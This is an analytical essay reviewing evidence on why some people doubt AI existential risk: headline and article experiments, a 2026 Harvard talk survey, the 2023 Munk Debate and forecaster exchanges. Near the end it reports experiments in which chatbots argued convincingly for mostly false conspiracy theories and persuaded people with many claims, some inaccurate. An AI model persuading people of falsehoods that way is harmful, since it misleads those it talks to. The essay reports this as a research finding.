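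A low p-value means that a difference this large would rarely arise if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and because a few of that many tests would produce low p-values by chance, they adjusted the p-values upward.

The headlines raised the ratings for existential risks by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, which is 6% or 7% of its length. On the ten-point scale the effect was only about 3% of the length, and after the adjustment it could easily be due to chance. In February the same headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of ordinary harms, so some of the effect may reflect general unease about AI. That would not be surprising, since headlines mostly state a danger without the reasoning behind it.

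The question is also a problem, because someone can think AI capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added a separate question about how likely each outcome was within ten years. Their article reports the headlines' effect on likelihood ratings only for immediate harms, and that effect was inconsistent. People in the June experiment rated existential risks well below immediate harms on both capability and likelihood. The headlines did not consistently distract people from immediate harms, but they also moved opinion on catastrophe only slightly.

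### The same warning in a different tone

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI is advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused only on the dangers, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

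Participants rated the level of risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The frightening article raised the ratings most and the hopeful one least. Among those who read the frightening article, 9% chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share choosing the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. However, readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which offset part of its effect.

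Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and a commenter pointed out that with only one article per tone, some other difference between the articles might explain the ranking. One possible explanation is that the hopeful article told readers that people are finding ways to manage the danger, which is also one of the main reasons skeptics gave in the tournament and the eight-week exchange. Readers who were told this worried less than those who weren't, so at least some of the public seems to treat it as a reason for less concern, as skeptics do.

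*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people from the US, the UK and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk. Some stories followed a single victim and others gave statistics on the same problem. Concern rose after every kind of story, and it rose more after the stories about one victim than after the statistical versions. The overall rise is only a before-and-after comparison, because the study had no control group that read nothing. Most stories dealt with harms such as deepfakes and biased facial recognition, but the most compelling was a fictional account of someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed.

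Reading about a single victim teaches people less about the size of a problem than reading statistics does. If it still raises their concern more, then a change in concern is a poor measure of how much they have learned.

### Surveys without a comparison group

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, reported much larger shifts, but its two studies compared people before and after, without random assignment or a control group. Its *Paper Summary* describes the first study, in which 500 Americans and Dutch people took part in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each group of 50 read or watched one media item, such as a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears or a Vox article. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos moved people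 more than articles did.

The researchers also asked people, before and after, to list three events that could cause human extinction. They counted people as more aware if AI entered their list or moved up it, which happened for about 40% of participants. But someone who has just read an article about extinction from AI has the example fresh in mind and can tell what the survey is about, so she may add AI to the list without having become more worried.

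In April 2023 the group repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven items, again with 50 people for each. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* gives these average increases:

| Item | Chance of extinction from AI | Concern, on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | about 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNBC | about 9 points | 1.3 |
| CNN | about 9 points | 1.5 |
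| *The Economist* | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 4 points | 0.9 |

The article by Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, raised participants' estimates of the probability the most. It raised concern no more than the article Yampolskiy co-wrote, which had barely a third of its effect on the probability. The Fox News video ranked higher on the probability than on concern. The researchers suggest that trusted outlets persuade more, since participants trusted Fox least and Fox had the smallest effects on concern. That is plausible, but the ranking is rough because only 50 people saw each item and the two measures order the items differently.

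### Ten arguments and one about music

In 2024, AI Impacts compared risk arguments by asking Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showing each of them one short argument, and asking again. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts describes this as a "small and scrappy poll". It included about 570 people over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round.

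AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments, one of which is much like Carlsmith's. For comparison, AI Impacts added an eleventh argument, that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and introduced it like the others as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity.

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rise for the ten real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. If 100 of the 500 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time even if both directions were equally likely. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place.

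Participants rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was among the three least effective at raising estimates. Ratings of how compelling an argument is may therefore mean little, and people's estimates may be a better guide to what they thought of it.

The arguments that raised risk estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as very destructive tools or change that comes too fast. Arguments about a new kind of agent, including the one like Carlsmith's, did less well. The argument from expert opinion, which cited experts who give extinction a chance of about 5%, did worst. Participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, so a commenter suggested that the 5% figure reassured many of them. But each argument had about 45 participants, so the differences between adjacent arguments in the ranking could be noise.

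AI Impacts' first round is the only one of these studies known to have shown counterarguments, which were listed beneath each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, and estimates rose overall.

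AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments or not, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed to the results. The counterarguments may have been good, or the mere presence of an objection may have made the argument seem doubtful. One reader proposed adding a reply to each counterargument to find out which. Either way, people who have followed the debate have seen both sides, so the first round is closer to a skeptic's situation than a one-sided article is.

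### Conversations with chatbots, and effects that last

None of these studies reports a follow-up survey weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory relied on earlier research in which about half of such an effect persisted. The best evidence that a short exposure can have a lasting effect comes from research on a different subject, conspiracy beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

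Firm believers in conspiracy theories changed their views after one conversation with a chatbot, which weakens the objection that experiments on the public cannot apply to people who have already made up their minds. But most conspiracy theories are about past events, so a chatbot can cite records that contradict them, while it has no comparable evidence to show a skeptic about what AI will do in 2080.

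Researchers do not yet seem to have run a randomized experiment on chatbot conversations about AI risk. In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a developer describes a chatbot that argues for taking the risk seriously. The evidence for its effect is users' own ratings of how much it changed their minds. The developer worries that users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Some users gave zero because they already agreed, and some AI safety researchers gave positive ratings although they were presumably already convinced.

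Such an experiment might well find a large effect. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in four experiments with 6,923 people that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, and this seems to be mainly because they supplied more information, faster. But AI systems can also persuade people of bad conclusions, as the title of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) states. If a chatbot raised skeptics' risk estimates, someone would still have to check whether its arguments were sound.

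### From the public to skeptics

When the Existential Risk Observatory first asked Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction, in December 2022, only 7% mentioned AI. The people in its experiments had therefore probably heard few of the arguments, but their average starting estimate was 13.5%. AI Impacts' participants started at 24%. The median skeptic in the eight-week exchange started at 0.1%, after months in a tournament on the subject. If unfamiliarity alone produced low estimates, the public should have started lower than the skeptics.

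The public's estimates of extinction risk may not mean much, since people give far lower ones when they answer in odds. The commenter who explained the failure of expert opinion also doubted that the median person really believes there is a one-in-nine chance of extinction, because the world would look very different if they did. If people's initial estimates are that unreliable, a rise of a few percentage points after they read an article is also hard to interpret.

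Even if the rise is real and skeptics would respond as strongly as the average member of the public, they would still be skeptics after reading the article. The rise from 13.5% to 20.3% multiplies the odds by about 1.6, which would take a skeptic who starts at 0.1% to 0.16%. To reach 20%, where the concerned participants in the exchange finished, the skeptic's odds would have to rise by a factor of about 250.

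Someone who has already considered and rejected the argument would probably move less than the public did. The public had little information and no firm view, so an article may have given them most of what they knew about the subject. A skeptic who knows the argument would learn little from a summary of it, which may also be why Field's randomized readings hardly moved AI experts. A better test would look separately at people who start near zero, which anyone could do because AI Impacts has published its data. The test would compare them with people who started equally low and read about music, because an estimate near zero has almost no room to fall and any change is likely to be a rise.

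Some members of the public also have settled reasons for rejecting the concern. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looks at the 26% of people who disagreed with the AI scientists' 2023 statement on extinction. Their most common reason, given in 36% of cases, was that other priorities matter more, and many named climate change. More information about AI might not change that judgement, since they could accept that the risk exists and still rank it lower.

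Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, instead attribute public indifference to bias. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilize them, while jobs and children had the most. They explain the weak response to existential risk by a wish to avoid thinking about death, a poor grasp of exponential growth, and difficulty caring about dangers outside one's own experience. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message.

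Their results don't support such a strong claim. A person can believe a risk is real and still prefer to campaign about her job, and Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. If people reliably shut out reminders of death, Johanna's frightening article should have raised risk ratings the least, but it raised them the most. Of her findings, only the article's lower credibility fits their explanation.

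More recent focus groups suggest that people's reactions to warnings of AI catastrophe depend on what they hear first. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious recorded how conservative and liberal Americans reacted to messages about AI. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the Hugging Face break-in, and only then catastrophe. This was not a randomized experiment, so it can't show that the order makes the difference.

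The public from which such experiments recruit is also changing. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 24% in December 2025, and to 34% after the incidents of summer 2026. In a Politico poll of 2,100 American adults in mid-September 2026, reported by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took the result to mean that Americans believe the warnings from AI companies' leaders. If the 2022 experiments were repeated, fewer participants would be new to the idea, and more of the skeptics would have already heard the warnings without being convinced.

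## Audiences polled before and after a public event

A book talk or public debate gives people more time with the arguments than a headline or short article, and they also hear some objections. The organizers of one talk and one debate about AI catastrophe polled their audiences before and after. Neither event had a comparison group, so the polls are weak evidence that the events caused any change in opinion. But the talk's organizers also asked people how much they already knew about the subject, which bears directly on whether skepticism comes from unfamiliarity.

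### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky about the danger of extinction from superhuman AI. He summarized the case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him on stage for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting what people want.

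Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an anonymous survey that 89 of about 180 attendees completed both before and after the event. The survey used AI Impacts' general question about extinction or severe disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

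The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because it can move only a whole range at a time, and a few people crossing the 60% line can move it. Of the 89 respondents, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 29 to 6 split. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 10,000 tries. People who left early probably don't explain it either, since at least 23 of the 40 who answered only the first survey would have had to lower their estimates to cancel the rise.

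### Newcomers moved most

After the event, the survey also asked how much people had heard or read about the arguments before that day. The changes differed greatly between the groups:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
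| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all and, judging by the totals, raised their estimate.)

As the unfamiliarity diagnosis predicts, people who had heard few of the arguments before the talk became more worried, while people who already knew them mostly kept their estimates. The groups' estimates did not differ significantly before the talk, so the experts' estimates had as much room to rise as anyone's.

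However, the same lack of difference is a problem for the diagnosis. If learning the arguments lastingly raises people's estimates, those who already knew them should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between prior familiarity and estimates before the event. Afterwards the correlation was −0.25, so people who had known less tended to give higher estimates. The diagnosis predicts a positive correlation.

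A first encounter with the arguments may raise people's estimates of the risk, and those estimates may later drift back down as the alarm fades or people come across objections. If so, testing people immediately after they hear the arguments will exaggerate how much familiarity matters. It would also be hard to say that newcomers' revised estimates were better informed than those of people who had spent longer on the subject.

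Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with Kestin's questions, such as the one about language models. If so, some knowledge would make people less worried, but only two experts lowered their estimates, each apparently by a single range. If experts were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, two who changed them would both lower them a quarter of the time.

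The correlations are uncertain too, because the sample was only 89 people. The true value of the −0.25 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.04 to −0.44. The poll could also have missed a modest correlation before the event. A correlation as strong as the 0.23 Field found between familiarity and opinion would be statistically significant in a sample this size only about 60% of the time.

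The familiarity question also came after the talk, so people had to recall how much they had known before it. Those who found the talk eye-opening might underestimate their earlier knowledge, while those who found it unconvincing might overestimate theirs. That would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were. Kestin and Soares could have avoided this by asking the question in the first survey.

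### Who comes to such a talk

The audience was not a random sample, because its members had chosen to attend a talk about the risk of human extinction from AI. The survey asked whether reducing that risk should be a global priority, using the wording of the statement that AI scientists signed in 2023. Before the talk, 93% of respondents agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a national poll in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Opinion may have shifted since those polls, but the audience was probably much more worried than the university around it. Only four of the 89 respondents were undergraduates.

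This kind of selection can hide a link between familiarity and worry that exists in the wider population. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people who know the subject well are worried, compared with 30% of those who know little. Among the well-informed, 10% attend, whether or not they are worried. Among those who know little, 10% of the worried attend but only 3% of the unworried, who have little reason to come. Out of every 1,000 people who know little, 30 worried and 21 unworried people would then attend. About 59% of these newcomers would be worried, almost the same share as among the well-informed attendees, although the well-informed are twice as likely to be worried in the wider population.

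The poll therefore can't show that familiarity and worry are unrelated in general. It also can't show how skeptics respond, because the audience seems to have included few of them. More than half put the risk at 40% or higher before Soares spoke. Kestin and Soares found that people's starting estimates didn't significantly predict who changed their estimate, but they don't report separately on people who started below 5%, the group that includes most skeptics in the studies of forecasters.

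Even those who gave high answers may have been less worried than they seem, because they were told to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Many skeptics in the tournament and the eight-week exchange expected governments or the public to step in before a disaster became permanent, and the assumption rules out much of that. In another invented example, someone might put the risk at 60% if nobody intervenes and 1% if somebody does. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will, her overall estimate is about 7%, but at Harvard she would have chosen the 60–80% range or the one below it.

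### Answering as expected

Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants give the answers they think the researchers want. It is most likely when a study's purpose is obvious, as it was at Harvard. Respondents knew that the organizers would compare their answers before and after the event, and they answered the same questions again right after an hour with an author whose book title states its argument. The speaker and the moderator also analyzed the survey and wrote it up themselves.

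Kestin and Soares acknowledge the risk of social pressure and say that anonymous polling reduces it. Anonymous respondents avoid embarrassment, but those who liked the talk may still want to give a helpful answer. This demand effect could also produce the pattern in the table, since people without settled views can go along with a speaker more easily than people with long-held views.

Politeness probably doesn't explain everything. About 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times, including 40% of those who had known only a little about the subject, and six people moved against the speaker. A follow-up survey a few months later, or a poll of a similar audience after a skeptic's talk, would have helped to separate lasting changes of mind from politeness.

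Respondents also became more confident in their estimates. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%, with the largest gains among people who had known little beforehand. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people updated their beliefs and came away with a clearer view. But a good speaker can also make people more confident by making a hard question sound simple. The survey did not test whether respondents understood the arguments better, so its results are consistent with either explanation.

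### The Munk Debate of 2023

At Harvard, a moderator raised the objections, and Soares was there to answer them. Three years earlier, two prominent skeptics had argued their own case before a large audience in Toronto, with equal time. The motion on 22 June 2023 was "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it.

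Each debater made a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements. Global News reported the main exchanges. Bengio and Tegmark warned that people could use AI maliciously and that increasingly capable systems could pursue goals that conflict with humanity's interests. LeCun replied that many more good people than bad people would have AI, and that the good people's AI would be more powerful. Mitchell called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than humans in every respect but lacks common sense about them, and said nobody would give unchecked power to a system without that common sense.

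Before the Munk Debate on AI, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI is an existential threat and 33% opposed it. Afterwards, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it, a three-point shift toward the skeptics. These figures are from the organizers' final tally, quoted in a comment on von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, reported a four-point shift, and rounding could account for the difference. The recording of the debate showed a provisional result of 61% to 39%.

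The second vote is unreliable because the voting system apparently failed at the end of the evening, and the organizers collected votes by email instead. Von Wendt points out that nobody knows how many people replied. If 500 did, and they were a random sample of the audience, the margin of error would be about four points, larger than the swing. People who answer such an email may also differ from those who don't.

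The side that gains votes wins a Munk debate, which favours the side that starts with fewer. If 9% of each camp had switched, 6% of the audience would have left the majority and 3% would have joined it, which matches the change from 67% to 64%. Bengio and Tegmark would then have lost even though both teams were equally persuasive. Munk Debates (2023) is also wrong to say in a summary that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, because 3% is the net change and the number who switched could be several times larger.

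Still, 92% of the audience had said beforehand that they were open to changing their minds, and the overall result hardly moved. Other Munk audiences have moved much further. Seven months earlier, a debate on whether to distrust the mainstream media produced a swing of 19 points.

Von Wendt, who takes the risk seriously, had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He thought LeCun and Mitchell seemed unfamiliar with standard ideas in AI safety, and that Bengio and Tegmark's arguments were hard for people new to the subject to follow. He wrote that skeptics could rely on familiar ideas, such as that people have always feared new technology. But the newcomers at Harvard moved further toward concern than anyone else there, so the arguments are not too difficult for a lay audience when nobody on stage argues the other side.

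His charge that Mitchell was unfamiliar with the arguments is also hard to test from the debate. She argued that a superintelligent AI would understand what people really want. The usual reply is that it might understand and not care. A commenter regretted that Tegmark and Bengio missed the chance to say so, so it is unclear whether Mitchell had an answer. LeCun's claim that developers will build AI to be docile is at least an attempt to answer that reply, since it concerns what the AI would want.

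Some of von Wendt's other readers were skeptics who clearly knew the standard ideas. One accepted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, but did not think it was much cause for worry. He wrote that it shows an AI with terrible goals is possible, but not that developers would find such goals hard to avoid. Another thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and harshly criticized Tegmark, but still moved toward Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had told him only things he already knew and agreed with. Two-thirds of the audience already believed in the threat, and the audience may have moved toward the skeptics for the same reason, because most of them had heard the skeptics' arguments less often.

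## What these studies can and cannot establish

Skeptics may give low risk estimates because they don't know the arguments, because they are biased, or because they understand the case and disagree with it. The table lists the main studies and the explanation each result counts against.

| Study | Who took part | What the researchers varied or measured | What moved | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
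| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | Four months of team discussion | Almost nothing on AI risk | Unfamiliarity, weakly, because some teams barely argued |
| Good Judgment review | Up to 33 superforecasters | Reading Carlsmith's report | Median total from 0.3% to 1%, with no estimate from before the reading | Unfamiliarity |
| Eight-week exchange, 2023 | 11 skeptics, 11 concerned | Reading, debate and calls | Skeptics from 0.10% to 0.12%, concerned from 25% to 20% | Unfamiliarity |
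| Forecasting panel, 2025–26 | Experts and superforecasters | The same question nine months apart | Superforecasters' forecast of AI's impact, twice as far as experts' | Bias, but only on AI's impact, since the question left out risk |
| Field's survey | 111 AI experts | Familiarity with terms, then a short random text | No detectable effect of reading | None |
| Gates's interviews | 97 AI researchers | Explaining two arguments in person | About half of those new to alignment accepted the first argument | Unfamiliarity as the only explanation |
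| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Employer and prior thought | Measured once; industry and academia both at 5% | Bias from financial interest, weakly |
| Experiments on the public | Hundreds to thousands of people each | Headlines, articles and stories | Small rises in concern | None, since few participants were skeptics |
| Harvard talk, 2026 | 89 attendees | An hour with a concerned speaker | Newcomers up 12 points, experts down 4 | None, since few attendees were skeptics |

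Most of the clear results count against unfamiliarity as an explanation for skepticism, because researchers have mostly given people arguments and checked whether their views changed. That is a sensible way to test whether people lacked the arguments, but it does much less to separate bias from reasoned disagreement.

### How much staying put can show

An example with invented numbers shows how much such a study can establish. Suppose an observer knows only that a woman gives a very low risk estimate, and thinks unfamiliarity, bias and reasoned disagreement are equally likely explanations. The woman then spends 80 hours on the arguments, and her estimate does not change. The observer thinks the chance of this was 20% if she had been unfamiliar with the arguments, 90% if she is biased, and 80% if she has reasons for disagreeing. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance,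 then dividing by the sum of the products, 0.633, gives the observer's updated probabilities.

| Explanation | Before | Chance that she stays put | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 11% |
| Bias | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 47% |
| Reasoned disagreement | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 42% |

The probability that skepticism reflects unfamiliarity has fallen by about two-thirds. Bias and reasoned disagreement started out equally likely, and the odds now favor bias by only 9 to 8. It would take about 20 such results, each based on new evidence, to make bias ten times as likely as reasoned disagreement.

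People who favor the unfamiliarity diagnosis could dispute the 0.2. If 80 hours is too short, and an unfamiliar person would keep their view 60% of the time, the probability of unfamiliarity falls only to 26%. They can also object that the organizers of the exchange chose skeptics whom the tournament had already failed to persuade, so the exchange is better evidence about those eleven people than about skeptics in general.

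The 0.8 is harder to assess, because nobody knows how often reasonable people keep their view after a long argument. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* provides a rough comparison, since only 24% of the scholars it surveyed said that no beliefs had shifted. If reasonable people keep their view only half the time, bias rises to 56% in the example and reasoned disagreement falls to 31%. But the scholars seem to have counted small changes, and one remarked that "Each theory has evolved a bit." By that standard, most of the skeptics in the exchange also changed their views, since five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

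Some people also have a mathematical reason to expect honest discussion to end in agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann: if rational people start with identical probabilities, and their current estimates and rationality are common knowledge among them, their estimates must be the same. It describes the assumption of identical starting probabilities as a problem in practice.

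The two groups in the exchange began from very different assumptions about how the world changes, which makes their lasting disagreement hard to interpret. Suppose both see evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Someone at 0.1% should move to about 0.3%, and someone at 25% should move to 50%. Both have responded correctly, and they are now twice as far apart in percentage points. Lasting disagreement therefore doesn't show that either person is biased, although bias may have influenced their starting points.

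The example also treats the explanations as exclusive, when they can combine. Someone who dislikes the idea of AI catastrophe may read the arguments carelessly and fail to understand them, so that bias causes the unfamiliarity. Rosenberg and colleagues add that beliefs may come partly from worldviews that people find hard to put into words. A skeptic who can't fully explain why a theory seems far-fetched to her might have good judgement, a prejudice, or both.

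### Different groups of skeptics

Skeptics have little in common besides a low estimate of the risk, so unfamiliarity may explain skepticism in one group and not in another. That explanation fits some AI researchers well, such as those in Gates's interviews who had not heard of AI alignment and accepted the argument once someone explained it. It doesn't fit the superforecasters in the eight-week exchange, who had studied the case for concern and could summarize most of it.

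Even if many skeptics in a group are unfamiliar with alignment, that doesn't show that a particular skeptic is. Of the researchers Gates interviewed who never accepted the alignment argument, about a third had already heard of alignment.

The public is probably the least familiar group, yet its initial estimates are far higher than the skeptics'. People who don't know the arguments may draw on a film plot or a general feeling about technology, or pick a round number. Unfamiliarity can therefore make an estimate too high as easily as too low, and knowing that someone hasn't read the arguments doesn't tell us which way their estimate would move if they did.

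The groups in which unfamiliarity has been tested well are not the groups most often suspected of bias. No study here has followed employees of the leading AI companies, who have the most money at stake, through months of argument. Field's survey gives a weak hint of a difference between industry and academia. Respondents in industry rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 3.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics. But only about 14 people from industry seem to have answered, and with so few, chance would often produce a gap of 0.3. The much larger AI Impacts survey found the same median risk estimate in industry and academia.

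So far, researchers have tested the unfamiliarity explanation on people it was less likely to fit. Superforecasters are used to looking up a subject before they make a forecast, while a busy computer vision researcher may never have had a reason to read about AI risk. Researchers have hardly tested the bias explanation on any group.

### The same tests for the concerned

The concerned participants also ended the exchange close to where they began. It would be inconsistent to attribute a skeptic's staying at 0.12% to bias and a concerned participant's staying at 20% to confidence in good arguments.

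How far each group moved depends on the scale. The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points and the skeptics' rose by 0.02 points, which makes the concerned group look much more flexible. In odds, the concerned group's median fell by a quarter and the skeptics' rose by a fifth, so the two groups moved about equally far. The gap between their odds shrank from a factor of about 330 to about 210. Few people in either group credited the other side's arguments for the change, so neither figure shows much about open-mindedness.

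The concerned also had an easier test, because they had no equivalent of the skeptics' assigned reading and worked far fewer hours. It is therefore less certain that they knew the other side's case. If the chance of unfamiliar participants not changing their estimates were 0.5 for the concerned instead of 0.2, there would still be a 23% probability that unfamiliarity explained their high estimates, about twice the probability for the skeptics.

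Other studies have the same slant. None of the texts that Field gave to AI experts argued that the risk is small, so his experiment couldn't show whether safety researchers would lower their estimates after reading a good skeptical essay. The Munk Debate and the first round of AI Impacts' experiment on the public gave more room to skeptical arguments, and concern fell slightly in both. Neither result is strong evidence, but the claim that exposure to arguments produces concern should also be tested on people who hear both sides.

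Both sides can appeal to reasoned disagreement to explain not changing their estimates. A concerned person might say that the skeptics rarely refuted a particular step of her argument, which may be a good reason to keep a high estimate. A skeptic can likewise say that nobody showed her an AI system doing the things the argument predicts.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the exchange suggested how the concerned might have come to trust argument too much. Academic philosophy is full of arguments that have plausible premises and convince their proponents, yet philosophers as a community don't converge, which taught the reader not to put much faith in argument. The LessWrong community also takes arguments seriously, but its members do reach agreement on some large questions, which could make them more optimistic about what argument can achieve. The reader added that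 the agreement might only show that people on the forum have similar personalities. This is a guess, and a skeptic could make the same one about superforecasters, who also share habits of thought and respect one another's opinions.

### Persuasive arguments and sound ones

Even if a study did raise skeptics' estimates, the arguments that persuaded them could be unsound. Recent experiments with chatbots show how easily unsound arguments can persuade people.

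*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of experiments in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned a chatbot that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance, although the researchers' automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. Participants whose chatbot argued for the theory also rated its arguments as stronger, and reported learning more new information, than those whose chatbot argued against it.

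The chatbot moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. Shifts that large were therefore about 2.3 times as likely when the chatbot argued for the side that was usually right. An argument that completely changes someone's mind is thus weak evidence for its conclusion, and the arguments about AI risk in these studies have mostly produced small shifts.

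In a later experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate information. When it argued for conspiracy theories, about 6% of its claims were clearly false, compared with 23% in the previous experiment, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. But mostly accurate claims still strengthened people's belief in theories that were nearly all false. A one-sided selection of true facts can mislead, so an argument for or against AI risk could mislead without containing an error. Fact-checking would also miss much of what matters in such an argument, since nobody can look up whether an AI system will seek power in 2060.

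*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers one reason why weak arguments can do so well. In its experiments on political opinions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted about 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across AI and human persuaders, while the number of accurate claims predicted about 75%. Listeners who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up, and listeners felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

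If this carries over to AI risk, a speaker who makes many claims quickly will persuade more people than a careful one who makes a few, even if the careful speaker has the better case. Some of the rise among newcomers at Harvard might come from how much Soares told them. An equally fluent skeptic might have moved the same people in the opposite direction, but nobody tested this. A sound argument can also fail to persuade because its presenters are dull or because listeners want a kind of evidence that doesn't exist yet.

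The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 participants, typically about ten months later. The AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Changes in belief about conspiracy theories have lasted better, at least for two months. No one knows which pattern applies to changes in views on AI risk.

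### A better experiment

A better study would recruit people with low and high risk estimates from the same source, such as authors at a machine learning conference. To limit selection effects, researchers wouldn't tell recruits the topic in advance. They would record everyone's risk estimate at the start, randomly assign people to different amounts of engagement with both sides, and ask again at the end and some months later.

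Researchers testing whether unfamiliarity explains skepticism about AI catastrophe would need to measure what participants already know before giving them any information. The second experiment in *Just the Facts*, with 903 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, is a useful model. Before random assignment, participants rated how much they agreed that they had heard many arguments against their belief and that they had discussed it with people who disagreed. The researchers averaged the two ratings into a score for prior exposure. They also asked whether participants had seriously considered that they might be wrong, and whether the arguments they had heard against the belief were weak. Belief fell by 14.6 points among participants who talked to a chatbot that argued against their theory, compared with 1.4 points in the control group.

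Prior exposure made no detectable difference to the size of the reduction. Each extra point on the five-point exposure score was associated with a reduction 0.6 points smaller, with a plausible range from 3.6 points smaller to 2.3 points larger. People who thought the earlier counterarguments had been weak did change their minds less. So people who say they have heard plenty of arguments can still change their minds when one answers their own reasons.

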